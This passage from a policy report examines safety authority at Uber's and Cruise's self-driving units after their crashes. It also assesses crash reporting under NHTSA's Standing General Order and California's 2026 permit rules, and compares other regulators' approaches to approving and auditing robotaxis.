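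The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* now lists the recommendation as closed and notes that another developer has acquired Uber's unit. The board closes recommendations for several reasons, including that the recipient has complied or that the advice no longer applies, so closure alone doesn't establish that anyone finished Uber's system. The 2024 audit of Aurora's safety programmes doesn't establish this either, because it examined Aurora's own organisation, not what happened to Uber's.

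This is a weakness in recommendations addressed to one company. The sale left the NTSB's advice without the recipient it was written for.

### Who held safety authority at Cruise?

Cruise looked better organised on paper. General Motors had told investors that safety was the "gating metric" for its self-driving business, backed by a safety management system (SMS). A gating metric must reach a set level before a company can move to the next stage, so the claim implied that Cruise would not expand until its safety figures reached that level.

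Removing the safety operators was the most important of these stages. California's regulators permitted Cruise to drive without them, but it is much less clear who at Cruise approved this, because neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent examined how the company made the decision.

Koopman believes that Cruise put business and publicity ahead of safety when it removed the operators. He argues that the cars' repeated interference with emergency crews gave ample warning that the company had acted too soon. These incidents are well documented, but they are weaker evidence about motive. Managers may have believed that a stalled taxi was a nuisance and not a sign that the cars were unready. If so, the company's test for removing operators counted collisions but missed this other kind of failure.

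An episode from August 2023 suggests that Cruise's internal safety gate had little effect. A week after the CPUC approved an expansion of the service, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the taxi's passenger, and the DMV then asked Cruise to cut back its operations. The gate should have led to that cut before a regulator asked for it, though Cruise might reply that one collision was too little evidence to change a figure based on millions of miles.

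Cruise had safety staff at the time of the October crash, but it created the post of chief safety officer only afterward. On the morning after the crash, its engineering and safety teams met at 7:45 and again at 10:35, between two meetings of senior leaders. In February 2024, when it had no driverless service running, Cruise gave the new post to Steve Kenner, who had earlier directed product safety engineering at Uber's self-driving unit.

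### Why the fleet kept running

By 6:45 a.m. on 3 October, senior leaders knew that a taxi had driven off with a woman underneath it, but they kept the fleet running. Koopman writes that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event and pointing to the cars' overall safety record.

Suppose the fleet drove half a million miles in the 24 days before Cruise stopped its driverless cars. Cruise had had one dragging in about five million miles. At that rate, the chance of another in those 24 days was about 10 percent. At the rates Cruise later gave NHTSA, it was between 0.5 and 5 percent. By this rough estimate, another dragging in October was unlikely, and Vogt was right that the event was rare.

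The chance of seriously injuring someone was not trivial, and Cruise would have lost little by pausing except fares and momentum. Unlike Waymo today, it could not credibly claim that people would be hurt if its cars were off the road. Short of a full stop, Cruise could have put safety operators back in the cars while engineers worked out why the taxi had moved, which would have needed no new software.

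Uber had no safety department in March 2018, yet it stopped testing in every city within a day of its crash. A death probably makes that decision easier than an injury does. The contrast with Cruise still suggests that an organisation chart is a poor guide to what a company will do after a crash, and that how its leaders interpret the event matters a great deal. Koopman recommends making a pause the normal response to a major event, which he thinks would also have given Cruise more credibility with its regulators.

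### The playbook Cruise set aside

Cruise had a written playbook for responding to a serious crash. Staff did not follow it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive", a phrase Koopman quotes from Quinn Emanuel's report.

This complaint is understandable, since people dealing with an emergency have little time to fill in forms, but they would have raised it in a rehearsal. Koopman notes that the investigators' account does not mention practice drills, and argues that companies need drills for a plan to work under pressure.

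Without the plan, the severity rating had a large effect. The incident team based its first rating on a description from remote assistance. For the 102 minutes before the team raised that rating, Cruise treated a woman's severe injuries as a minor collision. The higher rating brought more people into the response, and Vogt joined at 11:55, but news coverage then distracted the group from its real task of working out what had caused the crash and what to do next.

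The remote assistance staff and the street support staff, who knew the most about the Cruise crash, were contractors rather than employees. Koopman attributes the delay in understanding the crash largely to poor coordination between them and Cruise's managers in San Francisco, and advises companies to script what each team must pass on. A reporting system open only to employees, as Uber's appears to have been, would have excluded the first people at Cruise with reason to use it.

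### What makes the authority real

| | Uber, March 2018 | Uber, late 2019 | Cruise, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Safety under the head of operations | Separate safety department | Safety team, but no chief safety officer |
| Power to halt | Executives | Any employee could request a halt | Chief executive defended keeping the fleet on the road |
| Access to data | Cameras in the cars, footage rarely watched | Automatic reports to supervisors | Managers learned of the dragging about six hours after remote staff saw the crash |
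| Independence from launch dates | None, as the same manager oversaw testing | Safety teams separate from development and testing | Not examined by the investigators |

Information about a danger, the power to stop the cars, and a separate duty to do so are each of limited use without the others. At Uber, Miller had the information but no power to act on it. Cruise's leaders had the power on the night of the crash but did not yet know about the dragging. Once they knew, nobody with a separate duty to stop the cars seems to have been able to overrule them.

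Of the four powers, halting driving is probably the most valuable one for a company to give to many employees, because a halt is easy to reverse. If an employee needlessly stops a test fleet for one day each month, the company loses about 3 percent of its driving. The company can also make restarting harder than stopping, for instance by requiring the safety department's written agreement.

Stopping a whole fleet becomes riskier as the fleet grows and its safety record improves. Stopping all of Waymo's cars for a month would probably lead to several more serious crashes, so a single employee should not be able to do that on a hunch. But someone should be able to stop the cars from driving on one type of road or at certain times of day. Waymo used this narrower power to restrict freeway driving in 2026. However, it kept driving in Austin during school travel hours even though it has a safety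 board, so having a board does not guarantee that a company will be cautious.

Aurora's Safety Review Board, which approves driverless launches, is made up of senior leaders. They can see the whole safety argument and have the authority to reject a launch, but they also have the most to gain from launching. The only publicly known check on Aurora's first driverless trucks came from outside the company, when PACCAR, which supplies the trucks, asked for an observer. PACCAR could withhold its trucks, which gave it a kind of independence that Aurora's employees don't have.

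Outsiders know less about Tesla, which was not listed in the federal index of voluntary safety reports in August 2026. Tesla could at least have used such a report to describe who has the power to stop its cars.

### Systems that exist only on paper

Regulators and industry bodies increasingly expect a safety management system (SMS), but a company can write one without changing how anybody behaves. Vasquez's supervisor arrived at the scene straight after the collision but never asked her to take the drug test that Uber's policy required. Cruise had a playbook, but its staff abandoned it the first night they needed it.

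The objection is a good reason not to treat documents as proof, but documents are still useful. Because Uber had written down what it was supposed to do, the NTSB could show that the company had neglected drug testing. After the crash, Uber produced records of regular pre-employment and random tests, which are much better evidence than a policy.

Records of refusals would be better still. An auditor could ask how many times employees had requested a halt in the past year, how many requests managers had granted, and what happened to the employees who made them. A year with no requests might mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody thought asking was worthwhile. To help show which, the auditor could plant a concern, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails, and time how long it took to reach somebody with the power to act.

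It would also help to trace a few real incidents, such as the car on the pavement in Pittsburgh, from the first person who saw each one to the first person who could have stopped the cars.

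## What can a regulator check when the developer holds the evidence?

A regulator usually sees only what the company files or hands over on request, because the car records the evidence and the company stores it. An auditor inside the company, by contrast, can ask for any record.

In 2018 Arizona did not require Uber to submit anything before testing cars with a person in the driver's seat. Developers who wanted to run cars with nobody aboard had to give the state written statements, but the state had no way to verify them. Uber's camera footage and disciplinary records helped the NTSB explain the fatal crash, but they stayed inside the company until afterward.

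### What the NTSB recommended

In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent letters to the bodies it wanted to change this.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Not adopted. The reports are still voluntary |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the reports continually and judge whether the safeguards, including monitoring of operators, are adequate | Not adopted. Staff read the reports but do not assess them |
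| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | A 2021 statute on driverless cars kept the developer's written statement as the condition |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | As above |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do what the board asked of Arizona | The association can only advise, and state rules still differ widely |
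| Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed, after Uber sold the unit |

Arizona would probably have learned little from the application alone, because Uber's written policies looked sound. The group of experts was the more valuable part of the advice, because an expert could have asked how well Uber enforced those policies.

### California's permits and what Cruise filed

California required developers to get permission in small steps from two agencies. Cruise (2022) listed most of the steps in a letter asking the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to let it expand its paid service.

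| Date | Agency | What Cruise could then do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | CPUC | Carry passengers with a safety operator, in a pilot |
| June 2021 | CPUC | Carry passengers without one, in a pilot |
| September 2021 | DMV | Deploy driverless cars in part of San Francisco, at limited hours |
| June 2022 | CPUC | Charge fares for those rides |
| December 2022 | DMV | Drive anywhere in the city, at any hour, at up to 35 mph |
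| August 2023 | CPUC | Charge fares across that larger service |

Cruise sent the letter the day after the DMV's December approval. It enclosed a copy of that approval, a certificate that it complied with the DMV's rules, and an updated passenger safety plan. It also promised copies of its collision reports, and quarterly data that it would ask the commission to keep partly confidential.

The commission required a safety plan that dealt almost entirely with riders, covering topics such as hostile people near the car, getting in and out, complaints and Covid-19. To judge whether the car drove safely around everyone else, the commission relied mainly on the DMV, which relied mainly on Cruise.

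Cruise reported over 600,000 driverless miles. By Waymo's benchmark, a human driver would have about a one in eight chance of a serious-injury crash over that distance, so these were too few miles to show whether Cruise's cars were better or worse than people at avoiding such crashes.

### What San Francisco saw

Much of the independent evidence about Cruise came from people who worked on the streets. On 17 August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) wrote to NHTSA, which was considering an exemption for the Origin, Cruise's planned taxi without human controls. By then the city had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, up from 48 eleven months earlier.

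Most of the incidents were unexpected stops in places where a stopped car is a hazard. The fire department had filed more than 43 written reports of interference with its crews. Cruise cars had driven over fire hoses, failed to recognise caution tape and downed power lines, and not moved when firefighters directed them to. In May, three cars blocked a fire station.

Six days before the letter, ten Cruise cars had stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise first blamed a music festival more than four miles away for overloading the phone network. It later said a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars, making the car stop as though it had crashed. The city doubted this because cars had stopped on more than one street, but only Cruise had the data to settle the question.

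The city's figures have weaknesses. They come from complaints, which rise with the size of the fleet and with news coverage. Its letter also gives the number of other incidents involving several cars as 21, while the table beside it adds up to 28. But the city thought it was undercounting, since crossing guards and police officers seldom have time to write reports. It was also fair to Cruise, welcoming the fact that the cars obeyed speed limits and conceding that it was too early to compare their crash rate with human drivers'.

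The city complained mainly that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on these new hazards. Cruise preferred to report only the stops in which staff had to retrieve the car, which the city thought might be the smallest category of relevant stops.

The CPUC had approved Cruise's expansion a week earlier, on 10 August, by three votes to one, over the city's objections. On the day of the city's letter, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

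### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes. Before then, the agency relied on news stories, owners' complaints and companies that chose to contact it. In the order's first year, a report on a prototype's crash led to a recall, according to NHTSA.

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective that June. The amendment was one of the first two actions under a new federal framework for autonomous vehicles. The other opened NHTSA's exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

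| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | Report within one day, and again on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Lesser crashes involving an ADS | Monthly report | Monthly report, generally only if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |
| Updates | At set intervals, and when the company learned something new | Only when the company learns something new |
| Nothing to report | Monthly report anyway | No report |

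A crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) counts as severe if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

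NHTSA publishes the reports. Companies can ask it to withhold only the name of the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, in which the company describes what happened.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page on the data, warns that initial reports may be incomplete and that the reporting company need not have verified them. A company must pass on new information it receives but does not have to look for any. It still does not have to report how many cars it runs or how far they drive.

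The Cruise crash showed that the order is better at punishing misleading reports than at detecting them. Cruise filed its first report on time but did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and nothing on the form could have revealed the omission. NHTSA had the full video only because Cruise had sent it separately. The false report later gave NHTSA and federal prosecutors a clear violation to act on.

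Under the present deadlines, Cruise's first report would have been due on 7 October, the day after Forbes revealed the dragging. The extra days would have given an honest but disorganised company time to check its facts, but they would also have let a dishonest one stay silent for longer. Losing the scheduled second report is probably worse than the delay, because the ten-day deadline prompted Cruise's paralegal to ask colleagues for news, even though the answer he got was wrong.

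Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) argued that the changes ended some useful reporting and did little about companies that underreport. Consumer Reports had urged the government to keep the programme after Reuters reported that one of the president-elect's transition teams wanted to scrap it. The current order runs for three years, to April 2028. NHTSA has planned a permanent rule that might also require companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. Requiring those figures would fix the order's biggest flaw as a source of safety statistics.

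Even then, the order would cover only crashes, so a company would not have to report a taxi that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything.

### California's rules since April 2026

The California DMV now requires much more before it grants a permit, including a safety case that covers the risk of "exacerbating injury" as well as the risk of causing one. The risk of making an injury worse matches what happened to the woman under Cruise's taxi.

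The description of the safety case has to address 14 elements. One is the safety management system (SMS), for which the company must give examples of safety incidents it detected and how it dealt with them. This is a good requirement because a company whose system exists only on paper will struggle to produce examples. Another element is how the company tests its incident response plans, for instance with dry runs. Cruise might have discovered in a dry run that its playbook was too laborious to use.

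The element on post-crash response requires less than its title suggests. The DMV asks the company to describe how it communicates about the crash, supports the people involved, and manages the data. A company could describe all of this without explaining how the car decides whether to move. It would still have to support the general claim about exacerbating injury, so a reviewer would have grounds to ask how the car makes that decision.

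DMV staff review the safety case and may consult outside experts. The department does not collect all the evidence, which could be extensive and highly technical, but it can request more. Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk" and leave the DMV to decide when a testing application is "sufficient". Companies objected that the department was asking for more than the industry usually means by a safety case, including the definition in UL 4600, but the department rejected the objection.

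Under the California DMV's deployment rules, applicants for commercial deployment still certify many things themselves, including that the car is designed to obey traffic law, that they have a process for keeping its maps up to date, and that they are satisfied it is safe. Cruise could probably have signed all of these certifications in good faith in 2023.

The DMV also gets more data after it issues a permit. Companies testing in California must send it the full text of their federal crash reports, and would have to keep doing so even if NHTSA abolished its reporting order. They must report their mileage every month. They now report system failures that made the driver take over, rather than every time a test driver switches off the system, because the department concluded that the old reports contained little information about safety (California DMV, statement of reasons).

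Two of the new measures would have missed some of the problems described in this report:

- **Stalled cars.** Companies must report how long a driverless car was stuck in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the definition covers only cars that staff have to retrieve or that a person has to drive away, which is close to the narrow measure San Francisco complained about in 2023. The form does offer "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as an answer, which sits oddly with that definition.
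- **Hard braking.** Companies must report braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second if it takes 3 metres per second or more off the car's speed. They have to name the kind of object that triggered it, including "no recognized object", so the data should reveal needless stops. The rule applies only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. The lane in which the other car was speeding in Cruise's left-turn crash had a 25 mph limit. Uber's car in Tempe would have produced no report either, since its fault was that it did not brake.

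The rule on data recorders has a similar gap. A car must store its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years, but the rule sets no minimum for recording afterwards. A draft from the California DMV (2016) would have required recording for at least five seconds after the impact, or until the car stopped. In the Cruise crash, five seconds would have captured about the first three seconds of the dragging. Recording until the car stopped would have captured none of it, because the taxi stopped for 0.05 seconds before it set off again.

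Cruise's car recorded its 2023 crash, but the California DMV had difficulty getting the recording. The DMV can now demand video and other records of an incident, and suspend a permit if the company fails to respond. It can also restrict or suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

City officials can now also order a company to direct its cars out of an emergency zone, and the company must do so within two minutes. California will fine companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Half an hour is a long time at a fire, so the fine may not apply to many of the incidents that San Francisco described.

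The rules may not last in this form. The Teamsters have challenged them in court (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026), and the federal SELF DRIVE Act could override them.

### How other authorities compare

| | Safety case or SMS required | Who examines it | Data the authority can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Both | DMV, with outside experts if it wishes | Crash reports, mileage, system failures, stalls, hard braking, and records of incidents on request |
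| NHTSA, current law | Neither | Nobody routinely | Crash reports, and whatever it demands by order or in an investigation |
| SELF DRIVE Act, a bill | Safety case | NHTSA, if it asks to see it | The safety case, in addition to NHTSA's present powers |
| UN regulation of June 2026 | Both | An approval authority or the auditors it appoints | The safety case, audit results, and reports on cars in service |
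| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to later regulations | The transport secretary's officials | Safety information that the regulations require, and evidence that inspectors collect |

The UN regulation suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The United States does not approve vehicles this way, so the regulation will not require American companies to submit to an audit at home.

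Under the British Act, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The company behind it is then responsible for how it drives. The company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it was required to provide, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. These offences fit Cruise's conduct more closely than anything in American vehicle law, although silence in a meeting might not be an offence unless the regulations required the company to speak. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

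In 2026, NHTSA began planning federal rules that would define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, Claims Journal reported. With such tests, NHTSA could buy a car and test it without relying on the developer's evidence.

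Developers can prepare for a published test. A car might learn to stop for the official dummy in the official crosswalk but be worse at stopping for a person pushing a bicycle. NHTSA could reduce this problem by varying the details without notice. It would also have to think of the right tests, since a test of ordinary driving would not reveal what a car does when someone is underneath it.

### The Cybercab

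Tesla notified NHTSA that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable federal standard, and on 3 September 2026 it put a small number into commercial use in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency wants to see the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, in particular how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards did not apply.

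Zoox, whose robotaxi also departs from the standards, got its exemption from NHTSA first, while Tesla certified its own car and started driving. Manufacturers can take either route, but an exemption request lets NHTSA examine the evidence while the company waits for an answer. With self-certification, NHTSA has to review cars that are already on the road, and Tesla plans to expand its fleet. Tesla may be only slightly ahead of the rules, since NHTSA had proposed in June to stop requiring manual brake pedals in driverless cars. The agency also acted quickly, while few of the cars were in use.

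The query will not show whether the Cybercab drives well, whatever its outcome, because no federal standard covers driving ability. California's rules do not fill the gap in hardware checks, because applicants there certify that their vehicles meet the same federal standards or show that they have an exemption.

### Approval in advance or recalls afterwards

The case for approval in advance is that a recall usually comes only after an incident, which in Tempe was Herzberg's death. A regulator also has the most leverage before it grants a permit. A company that wants a permit will answer awkward questions promptly, whereas Cruise, which already had its permits, took ten days to give the DMV the full video.

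Two California agencies approved Cruise's cars at one stage after another, but neither found the software rule that let a taxi drive on after hitting a person. California's new safety case requirement would give a reviewer a better chance of finding such a rule, but the reviewer would still have to think to ask how the car locates a person it has hit.

Approval also goes out of date. California makes companies apply again when they change things like the area, hours, top speed or vehicle model. An ordinary software release does not appear to require a new application, though one caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. Requiring an application for every release would be a mistake, because it would delay repairs as well as faults.

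Recalls suit software better than they suit brakes or airbags. Waymo updated every affected car within 18 days of deciding to, without bringing any into a garage. But NHTSA first has to hear about the fault, then check that the remedy worked. Almost a year after Waymo's update, the agency opened its query into whether the school bus fix was adequate.

Approval in advance is most valuable when a company removes the operator from the car or greatly enlarges its service, because those steps expose many more people to hazards nobody has noticed. Between those steps, recalls are faster and probably safer than waiting for a permit, provided the regulator has information the company did not select.

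Some of that information already exists in school bus camera footage of Waymo's cars and firefighters' reports about Cruise's. A regulator could also check a random sample of the crash reports companies file. If a company reported 100 crashes and left something important out of five of the reports, a regulator that requested the full recordings of 20 crashes chosen at random would have about a 68 percent chance of catching at least one of the five. California can already ask for video to supplement a collision report, so it could start doing this without a new law. It would need staff who can read the recordings, and it should ask for the minutes after each crash as well as the seconds before.
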